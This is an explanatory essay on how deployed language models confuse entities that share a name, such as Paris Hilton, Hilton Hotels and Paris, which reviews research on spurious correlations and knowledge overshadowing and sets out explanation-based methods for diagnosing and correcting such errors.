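# Correcting spurious correlations in deployed language models through stakeholder feedback

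## The problem of a model that confuses Paris Hilton, Hilton Hotels and Paris

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word. It learns about the world from patterns in a very large body of writing, and some of those patterns are misleading. In its answers, the model can confuse two things that share a name or often appear in the same sentences. Such errors are awkward to correct after release, partly because the people who notice them can seldom change the model.

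*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports a workshop participant's account of language models that conflated Paris Hilton, the American celebrity, with Hilton Hotels and the City of Paris. The participant's organisation used these models but had no procedure for data scientists to expose and alter the correlations. The Partnership on AI, a research organisation whose partners include technology companies, civil society groups and universities, hosted the one-day workshop on explainable machine learning in February 2020. The 33 participants came from five countries and included 15 people in machine learning development, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers.

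That is a single piece of testimony. Bhatt and colleagues name neither the organisation nor the models, and they give no example of a wrong answer, so we cannot tell from it how often such confusion happens or how much harm it does. It does illustrate the problem, and they raise two open questions about it. The first is how to express a person's feedback on an explanation mathematically, such as an expert's remark that the word "Paris" should not have counted in an answer about hotels. The second is how to change the model using that feedback. They describe this step loosely ("update the model prior, in some sense"), which is fair for 2020.

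The workshop grew out of earlier interviews, according to the Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports those interviews, with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers, who used them to check and debug models before release, and end users hardly saw them. The sample drew heavily on the Partnership's own members and predates today's chat assistants, so it describes earlier practice. Still, the findings make the Hilton anecdote more surprising, because data scientists belonged to the group that explanations served best, and even they had no way to act on the explanation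 in that case.

### What the terms mean

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data that a model relies on although the link is not a reason for the correct answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers created one deliberately, by filtering restaurant reviews so that all the favourable ones, and only those, mentioned "ambiance". A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a favourable review whenever the word appeared. The interview study reports a case from industry in which a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling.

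A model can rely on grammar as a spurious cue, just as it can rely on a word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reports that a model which correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The model may simply associate Paris with France, whatever the grammar, so the paper's controlled experiment is better evidence. The experiment further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on sentences in which each kind of fact always came in its own grammatical pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but only 40% when the pattern belonged to another kind of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites, which ought to ruin the question, left accuracy at 93%, while random words reduced it to 13%. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore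 an extreme case, and the result with opposites is more worrying.

Entity confusion means attributing to one person, organisation or place what is true of another, usually one with a similar name. An invented example is a model answering that Paris Hilton has a population of two million. A spurious correlation can cause entity confusion but does not always do so, since the "ambiance" model relies on one without confusing any entities. Paris Hilton is a great-granddaughter of the hotel chain's founder, and the chain has hotels in Paris, so a correction that removed every link among the three would fix one error but introduce several others.

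Current models can tell entities apart, but imperfectly. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined how five models represent names internally, and scored them on whether mentions of the same entity cluster together and mentions of different entities stay apart. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Models can know a lot about a person and still mistake another name for theirs. The three models in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) recognised nearly all the public figures tested and recalled their gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time, but they also took slightly altered spellings of a name for the famous person. This helps with typing errors but does harm when the altered spelling is somebody else's name.

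A local explanation is information about why a model gave a particular output. In the Hilton case, it might be a list of the words in a question, each with a number for how much it pushed the model towards "hotel chain". A global explanation is about how the model behaves in general, and might be the discovery that some part of the model responds to the celebrity, the company and the city alike. The workshop participants did not agree on a definition of explainability, but every definition they offered included a context, a stakeholder, a purpose and some degree of summary. One participant warned that an explanation computed after the fact may not reflect what goes on inside the model.

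A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the model's answers: developers, domain experts, users, regulators and the people the answers describe. In the Hilton case, the stakeholders are the data scientist at the workshop, a traveller looking for a room, the hotel company's lawyers and Paris Hilton herself. They will not all want the same correction, because the traveller only needs the booking to be right, while Paris Hilton may care about answers that travellers don't ask for.

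### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge on a page

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. After each attempt, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers inside it, so that more likely words score higher. It repeats this over millions of sentences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers, which adjusts the weights again.

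OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the texts they were trained on. Even if some passages survive nearly word for word, the weights contain no entry on Paris Hilton that a data scientist could edit. Whatever the model has learned about her is stored in numbers that also help produce answers about other people, hotels and cities.

Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged. When a question comes in, software around the model searches a collection of documents or the web and places a few pages in front of the model together with the question. This is one reason why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. A librarian can correct a page in a minute, and the next answer can draw on the corrected text, whereas correcting a fact held in the weights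 requires changing the weights. However, the model still uses its weights to read the fetched pages, so old associations can affect how it interprets them.

### Three origins of one wrong answer

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's assistant who runs the Hilton chain, and the assistant names Paris Hilton. This example and its variants below are invented. The traveller sees one false sentence, but it could have come about in three ways.

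The wrong association may lie in the model's weights. In that case, the model linked the surname Hilton to the hotel company without retrieving anything. Fixing this requires changing the weights, suppressing the part of the model that carries the association, or adding a correction outside the weights that overrides the answer.

The system may instead have fetched two accurate pages, a biography of Paris Hilton and a company profile of Hilton Hotels, and the model wrongly merged them, writing as though they had one subject. This mistake is easy to make in English because "the Paris Hilton" can be a hotel. The fix is to separate the subjects before the model reads the pages, for instance by attaching to each page an identifier and a short description of the person or company it covers.

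Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) apply that remedy to a related task in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They extract facts from a model and file each under a numbered, described entity, so that Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film get separate entries. When they checked samples of the merges by hand, 2 out of 100 merges of identical names were wrong, as were 9 out of 100 merges of different names. The facts came from a model rather than from fetched pages, but the matching problem is much the same, and the figures suggest that identifiers reduce wrong merges without eliminating them.

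In the remaining variant, the error comes from a retrieved page. For example, a travel blogger writes that Paris Hilton runs Hilton Hotels, and the model repeats the claim. Editing the weights would be a mistake because the model worked as intended. The operator should remove the blog from the collection, rank better sources above it, or ask the blogger for a correction.

A few simple checks can tell these causes apart. The operator turns retrieval off and asks the question several times, because the answers can vary. If the error persists, the association is in the weights. If it disappears, the operator reads the pages that the system fetched. If one of them makes the false claim, that page is the source of the error, and if they are all accurate, the model probably merged them wrongly. These causes can also combine. A model that already associates the celebrity with the company is presumably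 more likely to merge two pages about them. The blog may also have been in the training text, in which case deleting it from the search index would not remove its effect on the weights.

### From a complaint to a tested correction

In the interview study, people can use an explanation once, as a check or a justification, or they can use it to say how the model should change. Fixing the Hilton case requires the second use, which researchers had worked on for years before the workshop. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 such studies and found a common sequence in which people receive an explanation and give feedback that changes the model.

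The review's leading example is a program that sorted newsgroup messages by topic. Crowdworkers looked at explanations of ten of its decisions and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the program, which did better on new text after each of three rounds. This method would not work for the Hilton case, because deleting "Paris" and "Hilton" from a language model's training data would also delete what the model should know about the person, the hotels and the city. Only two of the 15 studies used pre-trained language models, so the review supports the sequence of explanation, feedback and correction much better than it supports any particular repair for the models now in use.

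Correcting a deployed model begins with a report, because someone outside the development team usually meets the error first. The organisation then diagnoses the error, using tools such as explanations and the retrieval check. Next, it gathers feedback from people who know the right answer, makes a change, and tests whether the change worked and what else it altered. If the test fails, the organisation returns to diagnosis. Its options at each step depend heavily on whether it holds the model's weights.

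| Step | Developer with the weights | Company that rents access |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Gathers complaints from all its customers and their users | Gathers complaints from its own users and forwards them |
| Diagnosis | Can inspect the model's internals, the training data and the fetched pages | Can reword questions, switch off its own retrieval and read its own pages |
| Feedback | Can ask experts about answers and about internal features | Can ask experts about answers, sources and the effect of changed wording |
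| Change | Can retrain, switch off features, edit weights or correct answers outside them | Can correct its pages, its instructions to the model and its store of approved answers |
| Test | Must check many unrelated uses before release | Must check its own uses, again whenever the developer replaces the model |

People outside the developer's staff can also give feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the examples of a model that classifies medical records, whose developers need doctors to judge the explanations, and an email program whose users correct its suggested categories as they work. Users and the people a model describes can report an error and say what would be right, but they depend on others for every later step.

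The renter's column once included fine-tuning for many companies. They could pay to train a rented model a little further on their own examples, while the developer kept the weights. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve version of this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it could no longer start from 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company cut off new training for those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to begin new training jobs. Models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base model. A travel company that can no longer fine-tune through the service can override a wrong association from outside the model or report it to OpenAI. It can also move to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and take on the work in the developer's column,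 including the tests.

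## Why language models confuse entities

If the travel assistant still names Paris Hilton as head of the hotel chain with retrieval turned off, the mistake happens inside the model, somewhere between reading a name and producing a fact. Researchers have traced this process fairly well for simple facts about famous people and places. They know much less about how it fails when two names overlap, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related errors rather than entity confusion itself.

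### From a name to a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, and components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced factual recall in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The researchers ran a model on a question about an entity it could recall facts about, and again on a question about one it could not. They then copied pieces of the first run's internal state into the second to see which pieces brought back the first run's answer.

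Recall worked much as earlier researchers had found in other models. Early attention heads gather the whole name into its last token, so that "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" comes to represent the basketball player. Later heads pick out the attribute needed to answer the question and carry it to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word. Ferrando and colleagues review earlier work that describes an intermediate step, in which processing blocks in the early layers add what the model has learned about the name to its representation. Recall can fail because this step adds too little information or because the later heads extract the wrong attribute.

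A model could confuse Paris Hilton with the hotel company because her name ends in "Hilton", as do the names of many hotels. If the early heads move too little information about "Paris" to the "Hilton" token, the later heads will read a representation that is mostly of the company. Hotel words also often follow "Hilton", and training adds to the problem by rewarding the model for making them likely there. This explanation is an inference from the mechanism, because Ferrando and colleagues compared known names with unknown ones and did not compare two known entities that share a name.

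Hu and colleagues give examples of both difficulties from their manual checks of facts extracted from a model. Two women named Eleonora Gonzaga lived about a century apart. The Linux software GSettings and dconf have different names, but one typically stores data for the other, and the checkers marked a merger of the two as false. Merging was a separate step after the model had produced its facts, so these cases show which entities are hard to separate but not how the model confuses them during recall.

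### When the commoner fact wins

A question usually sets several conditions, but a model may answer as though it contained only some of them. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this error knowledge overshadowing. Condition A overshadows condition B when the model gives about the same answer to both together as to A alone. In symbols, p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A), where p is the probability that the model gives answer y.

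Suppose a user asks, "When did the Paris Hilton open?" The words "the" and "open" indicate a hotel. If the model gives more weight to the celebrity's name than to those words, it answers with the year she was born. It can make this mistake without having read any false sentences, because the year is correct for her and the question makes sense for a hotel.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model by questioning OLMo. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each condition appeared. Asked for famous homosexual marriages, OLMo listed Barack and Michelle Obama. The training text had 15,446 mentions on the heterosexual side and 4,045 on the homosexual side. Asked who was *not* a physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. These few chosen questions show that the error exists, but not how common it is.

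The controlled experiments are better evidence that frequency causes the confusion. Zhang and colleagues trained five models further on invented facts, with 10 to 100 examples of a common pattern for each example of a rare one. In all four tasks, the models gave the common answer to the rare question more often as the imbalance grew. For questions about where an event took place, the rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 51.2% to 74.4%.

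I don't expect the same rates for real hotels and celebrities. The places in these experiments were arbitrary, so nothing about an event made one location more plausible than another, and the model had to memorise the exception or fall back on the majority. Real facts support one another, so a model that has learned that a building has rooms and a reception desk should be less likely to attribute a birthday to it.

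Overshadowing seems to be a side effect of a model's useful ability to generalise. A model that generalises applies a pattern to cases it has not seen, and sometimes to exceptions it should have recalled. The error became more frequent when Zhang and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a training setting that encourages general patterns over memorisation.

A model can also store the rare fact while the common one suppresses it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, compared a model's predictions with and without the neglected word in the question, then favoured answers that depended on that word. On questions about when events happened, this raised Llama-2's rate of exact answers from 41.4% to 65.0%. Because the technique involved no further training, the model had almost certainly already learned the facts it recovered.

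### The log-linear law

The 2025 paper also proposes a formula for how often overshadowing occurs. Its measure, R, is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens and related R to three quantities:

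- P, relative popularity, is the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one.
- L, relative length, is the length of the shared words plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" rules out a politician, so L is 7 divided by 1. A model that answers "Kim Jong Un" has neglected that one word.
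- S, model size, is the number of weights.

When length and size are held constant, the law for popularity is R = α log(P/P₀), where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying P by ten therefore always adds the same amount to R, whether P goes from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100. Length and size have formulas of the same form with their own constants.

In the 2024 results for Llama-2-7B, for example, R on the location questions rose by 23.2 percentage points as the ratio increased from 10:1 to 100:1. With base-10 logarithms, α is therefore 23.2 points, and P₀ is about 0.06. A line through the results at these two ratios predicts R at the two ratios in between. The same calculation works for the time questions.

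| Common to rare | Location, predicted | Location, measured | Time, predicted | Time, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | (used for the line) | 51.2% | (used for the line) | 45.7% |
| 25 to 1 | 60.4% | 59.4% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
| 50 to 1 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 63.0% | 58.8% |
| 100 to 1 | (used for the line) | 74.4% | (used for the line) | 70.5% |

The fit is very good for location and mediocre for time. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law on artificial sequences and used it to predict error rates after further training on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 54%.

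Suppose a model has read 50 sentences about the celebrity for every sentence about a hotel called the Paris Hilton (the ratio is invented). The location line gives an error rate of about 67%, and doubling the number of sentences about the hotel would lower it by only seven points. The 67% figure does not transfer to the real Hilton case, but the slow improvement may well transfer. The line reaches 100% at a ratio of about 1,270 to 1, and an error rate cannot go higher, so the line must bend somewhere. Sentences about a celebrity could easily outnumber those about an obscure namesake by more than that ratio.

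Model size is the least convincing part of the law. In the 2024 experiments on artificial data, five Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had average error rates of 77.3%, 78.7%, 78.4%, 78.4% and 82.1%, from smallest to largest. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest model had a higher error rate than the largest. Llama-2 and Mistral, with seven billion parameters each, averaged above 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

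The 2025 paper includes a case much like the Hilton problem. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a different, well-known paper on scaling laws whose title shares words with this one. This is only one answer, however, and the experiments behind the law did not involve namesakes.

### Names with two meanings

Tests on ambiguous names bear more directly on entity confusion. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) chose 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Boeing and Disney. They first confirmed that six models could describe both meanings, then asked each model to group the names, which revealed the meaning it preferred. Next, they asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They counted an answer as correct if it used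 the right meaning, even if the date was wrong.

The models chose the correct meaning 85.4% of the time when the question fitted their preferred meaning and 74.5% when it fitted the other. Stating the entity's type, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. The preferred meaning was generally the more popular one, measured by Wikipedia page views. Boeing the company gets nearly 1.5 times as many page views as its founder, and no model gave the founder's date of birth when asked for the date of birth of "Boeing". For Tesla and Disney, models tended to pick the person, who is more popular than the company.

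"Hilton" is the same kind of name, a founder's surname that became a company's name. All six models tended to interpret such names as the company. Although nobody tested these examples, the models would probably take "Hilton" alone to mean the hotels and "Paris Hilton" to mean the celebrity.

The study's scores overstate how often models mixed up facts, because they combine entity confusion, as defined here, with another kind of error. A model confuses entities when it attributes one entity's fact to another, such as by giving a company's founding date as a person's date of birth. If it replies that Amazon is a company and has no gender, it has misunderstood the question but said nothing false about the mythical Amazons.

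Larger models did better in this test, which seems to contradict the overshadowing law. Gemma, with seven billion weights, chose correctly 77.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 91.9%. This is probably because the law applies to models trained on the same data, whereas GPT-4o differs from Gemma in training as well as size and probably knows more about the rarer meanings. All six models are now at least two years old, so the scores are out of date, but newer models may still prefer the popular meaning.

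Asking a model to check itself did not work well. GPT-3.5 responded that 5 December 1901 was not the date of birth of "a person Disney", but its explanation gave that date as Walt Disney's date of birth.

### A surname as a false clue

A wrong answer is easier to manage if the model shows some sign of uncertainty. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether spurious correlations remove those signs. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models resembling GPT-2 on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people. For half of those people, they also trained the models on 30 question-and-answer pairs per person. They kept the second 10,000 people for testing only.

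The researchers linked surnames to attributes with a strength ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. For example, if the surname Howell is linked to Camden, a Howell's birth city is Camden with probability ρ and is otherwise picked at random from all the cities. At ρ = 0, surname and birth city are unrelated. At ρ = 0.9, guessing the birth city from the surname is right slightly more than nine times in ten, even though the surname doesn't cause anyone to be born in a particular city.

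To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training text and changed their middle names to create strangers. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups and applied five methods for separating remembered answers from made-up ones. Three methods measured the model's uncertainty about its words, one used its attention, and one was a simple classifier trained on its internal state. Some worked well at ρ = 0, when the model had no basis for guessing a stranger's birthplace. Their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, because the model could then use the surname to answer confidently about strangers too.

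This part of the study comes closest to namesake confusion, but it does not establish the cause. A model asked about a stranger with a familiar first name and surname might reproduce the original person's birthplace or give the city associated with the surname, and at high ρ these are usually the same city. A second experiment distinguishes these explanations better. The researchers trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, on the invented people and tested it on randomly generated strangers who were not altered copies of anyone. The detectors failed again at high ρ, and the answers increasingly matched the surname's city.

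Refusal training did not solve the problem either. The researchers added training questions about unknown people with "I don't know" as the right answer, then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people with similar names. A stronger correlation made the models worse at recalling facts about the known people and less likely to refuse questions about the unknown ones. Models with up to about one billion weights did no better than those with 100 million. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute also did not carry over to others, so a model that refused questions about unknown people's birthplaces might still invent their employers.

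When Wang and colleagues tied a particular attribute to a particular wording of the question instead of a name, detection and refusal deteriorated in much the same way. This correlation resembles the link between grammar and facts that Shaib and colleagues found in OLMo-2.

A mathematical model suggests why confidence is a poor guide here. Wang and colleagues imagine data in which a visible pattern predicts a yes-or-no label 99% of the time in one region and nothing predicts it in another. With yes as +1 and no as −1, the average label where the pattern favours yes is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, for certain methods that memorise their training examples and still generalise, outputs on new examples of this kind will approach 0.98. A detector that flags outputs below, say, 0.9 will therefore miss the 1% of examples that break the pattern. A method that only memorised would be easy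 to check, because its confidence would be low on every new example, but it would be useless for those examples. The proof covers simplified learning methods and very wide networks, so it offers an explanation for what real language models do but doesn't guarantee that they behave this way.

### Co-occurrence in GPT-5 and other large models

A model with one billion weights is tiny by current standards, and nobody can set ρ in the training text of a commercial model. Wang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, they took the majority answer from ten attempts and measured how often the entities in the question and in that answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of articles that mention both entities divided by the number that mention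 at least one.

As this score rose, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently, even when the answers were wrong. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could test only these two signals through the companies' interfaces. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they also ran detectors that need access to the model, and most did barely better than chance on the fifth of questions with the highest scores.

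When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the association with her profession overrode the association with her name. But her name was also more similar to the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so it may have pushed the model toward the same mistake.

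Co-occurrence is only a proxy for spurious correlation, mainly because entities also co-occur when they are truly related. Articles about Paris Hilton mention Hilton Hotels because of her family, and a high score doesn't show whether a model represents this connection correctly or wrongly treats her as the head of the company. Wikipedia is also only part of these models' training data. In addition, the score can be low for closely associated entities when one is much better known than the other. Suppose 200 articles mention Paris Hilton, 1,800 mention Hilton Hotels and 100 mention both. Half of the articles that mention her also mention the company, but the score is only 100/1,900, or about 0.05.

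The tests on large models are consistent with the controlled result, but they don't prove that the cause is the same. Questions with high scores may also differ from the rest in difficulty or subject, and the researchers did not change the association to see whether the answer changed, as they could with invented people. The tests also don't show whether scale helps, because they don't compare larger and smaller versions of one model.

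### Recognising a name without knowing whose it is

Models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found it with sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to split a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones.

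In 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced later attention heads' attention to the name, which directly interferes with recall. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

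Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal, according to a summary in the online post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*. A blogger's review of the paper illustrates how this can fail with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact it needs.

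In the Hilton case, such a signal is of limited use because it tracks familiarity, not identity. "Paris Hilton", "Hilton Hotels" and "Paris" are all familiar, so the signal would not stop the model from answering about the wrong one. Gemma's "unknown" feature did respond to the slightly altered name "Michael Joordan", but the models in *When the Text Is Silent* treated slightly altered names as referring to the famous person. Neither result shows what happens when both names are famous.

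### Mixed-up evidence in 2026

No published study seems to measure how often the leading models of 2026 confuse namesakes. The closest recent work is on agents, models that carry out tasks by searching and using software. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) looked for answers in which an agent chooses one entity and then makes claims about it that its own evidence does not support, such as recommending one laptop but quoting another's battery life. Across four open models and four kinds of task, the share of runs with such claims ranged from 0.4% to 54.1%.

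Only some of these claims are entity confusion. Zhu and colleagues also count cases where the agent presents a customer's wish as a feature of the product, and cases where it contradicts what it has just read. In the telecom task, every claim they counted from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B borrowed a fact from another entity. In the shopping task, between 1.6% and 29.5% did, depending on the model, and most of the rest presented customers' wishes as product features. The study did not test shared names, so it is closer to the version of the Hilton case where a model merges two accurate pages than to the version where the association is in the model's weights.

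These errors were also much easier to detect than the ones Wang and colleagues studied. A method based on the agent's internal state just before each claim scored 96.2% on a set of shopping claims, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The shopping agent had been given the correct facts, so its internal state could reflect a conflict between them and the claim. A model whose only information about a stranger is a misleading surname has no correct facts that could conflict with its claim.

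## Finding the wrong association with explanations

Once a developer knows that an assistant names Paris Hilton as head of the hotel chain, the developer needs to find the association behind the answer. The model's confidence is little help, because a spurious correlation can make the model confidently wrong. An explanation can help more by scoring the words in the question, showing what happens when one of them changes, pointing to related training text, or describing what the model's internal features respond to.

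### Scoring the words in a question

An attribution score is a number saying how much one part of the input contributed to an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that computes these scores without looking inside the model. It needs only a question and the ability to query the model. LIME deletes random sets of words from the question, records the model's output for each shortened version, and fits a simple formula to the results:

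g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

Here z′₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w₁ is that word's attribution score. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the model's probability of giving the answer under study. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes versions close to the original count for more, with D the distance from the original and σ a setting for how quickly the weight falls off. LIME also limits how many words can have a score, so that people can read the result.

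Suppose a model answers "When did the Paris Hilton open?" with the celebrity's year of birth. In this invented example, the probability of that answer is 0.9 for the full question, 0.1 without "Paris", and 0 without "Hilton" or without both words. An explanation can approximate these probabilities with a formula that adds a score for each word present to a constant. If the four versions count equally, the best fit gives "Hilton" a score of 0.5 and "Paris" 0.4, with a constant of −0.2. The scores correctly show that both words matter. However, the formula predicts 0.3 without "Paris", three times the true figure, and an impossible −0.2 without both words. These errors arise because the formula treats the words' contributions as separate, but the words identify the celebrity only as a pair.

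Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a formula of this kind may not be faithful to a model in which words interact strongly, and suggest reporting how well the formula fits the sampled versions. The scores also vary by chance because LIME samples the versions at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

Gradient methods compute attribution scores from the model's weights. A language model represents each token as a vector, xᵢ, and the gradient ∇f with respect to xᵢ measures how quickly the output changes as that vector changes. One common score is the product of the vector and the gradient, xᵢ · ∇f. Computing it for every token requires only a single backward pass through the model, which takes much less compute than querying the model with thousands of altered questions.

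Gradients are limited because they measure the effect of small changes. If f is a probability computed from a raw score s by the usual S-shaped curve, its slope with respect to s is f(1 − f). That is 0.25 when the model is undecided but only 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so when the model is confidently wrong, the words that caused the error can get tiny gradient scores. Ribeiro and colleagues note this problem, and developers can reduce it by taking the gradient of s instead.

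A high score for "Hilton", even if accurate, does not show whether the model linked the word to the company or the woman. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, therefore treat such scores as a first step towards an explanation.

### Swapping a name or a context word

A swap test replaces one word and checks whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a counterfactual as the smallest change to an input that makes the model answer differently. In symbols, x′ minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). A tester who already suspects a particular word can swap it without searching for the smallest change.

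*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that answers vary between runs, so the invented table below shows the share of 100 answers that name Paris Hilton. Assistant A has the wrong association in its weights, while Assistant B has fetched the travel blog that makes the false claim.

| Question | A, retrieval on | A, retrieval off | B, retrieval on | B, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
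| Who runs the Hilton chain? | 64% | 71% | 66% | 3% |
| Who heads the Hilton chain? | 62% | 69% | 67% | 2% |
| Who runs the Hilton corporation? | 25% | 30% | 63% | 2% |
| Who runs the Hyatt chain? | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Changing "runs" to "heads" should make no difference, and the small changes in that row are within chance, since a share near 65% of 100 answers is uncertain by about nine points either way. Changing "Hilton" to "Hyatt" eliminates the error, so Assistant A does not associate Paris Hilton with hotel chains in general. Changing "chain" to "corporation" reduces A's error rate from 71% to 30% with retrieval off, which suggests that "chain" makes A more likely to name the celebrity, perhaps because articles about her mention the family's hotel chain. The same change barely affects B while retrieval is on, because the blog contains the claim however the user words the question.

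Turning retrieval off separates the two causes. Assistant A still makes the mistake, slightly more often than before, since it no longer has accurate pages that sometimes correct it. Assistant B almost stops making it. This interpretation is an inference from how retrieval works. But some assistants may become more cautious without pages to rely on, so an error could disappear for reasons unrelated to what the pages claim.

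To check whether Assistant B took the claim from the blog post, the tester replaces "Paris Hilton" in the post with an invented name, such as "Jane Moore", and turns retrieval back on. If Assistant B now names Jane Moore, the claim came from the post. The same technique can test whether Assistant B wrongly merged two accurate pages. If the shared name caused the merge, giving the woman in the biography a different surname should end the error.

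A replacement word can change more than the tester intends. Hyatt has no celebrity namesake, but it also differs from Hilton in size and in how often people write about it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing one concept at a time can miss interactions between concepts, and that artificial edits may produce unrealistic inputs. They used pairs of similar cases from real datasets instead. Nobody has such a dataset for the Hilton confusion, so a tester would have to try several replacements for each word. The tester would still miss the effect of "chain" if they never thought to change it.

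### Tracing an answer to the training data

A swap test can show that "Hilton" triggers the error but not which training examples taught it to the model. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, which would be prohibitively expensive for each of billions of documents. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Their method takes the trained weights θ, the training examples z and a test example z_test. It uses the loss L, a measure of how badly the model does on an example, and computes

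I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which the training example z pulls the weights. The Hessian H describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the weights, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the weights shift. The gradient for the test example converts that shift into a change in the test loss. Removing one of n training examples changes the test loss by about −I/n.

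The output is a ranking of training examples. In the Hilton case, the developer would use the false answer as the test example. A training sentence with a strongly negative I lowers the loss on that answer, making the answer more likely.

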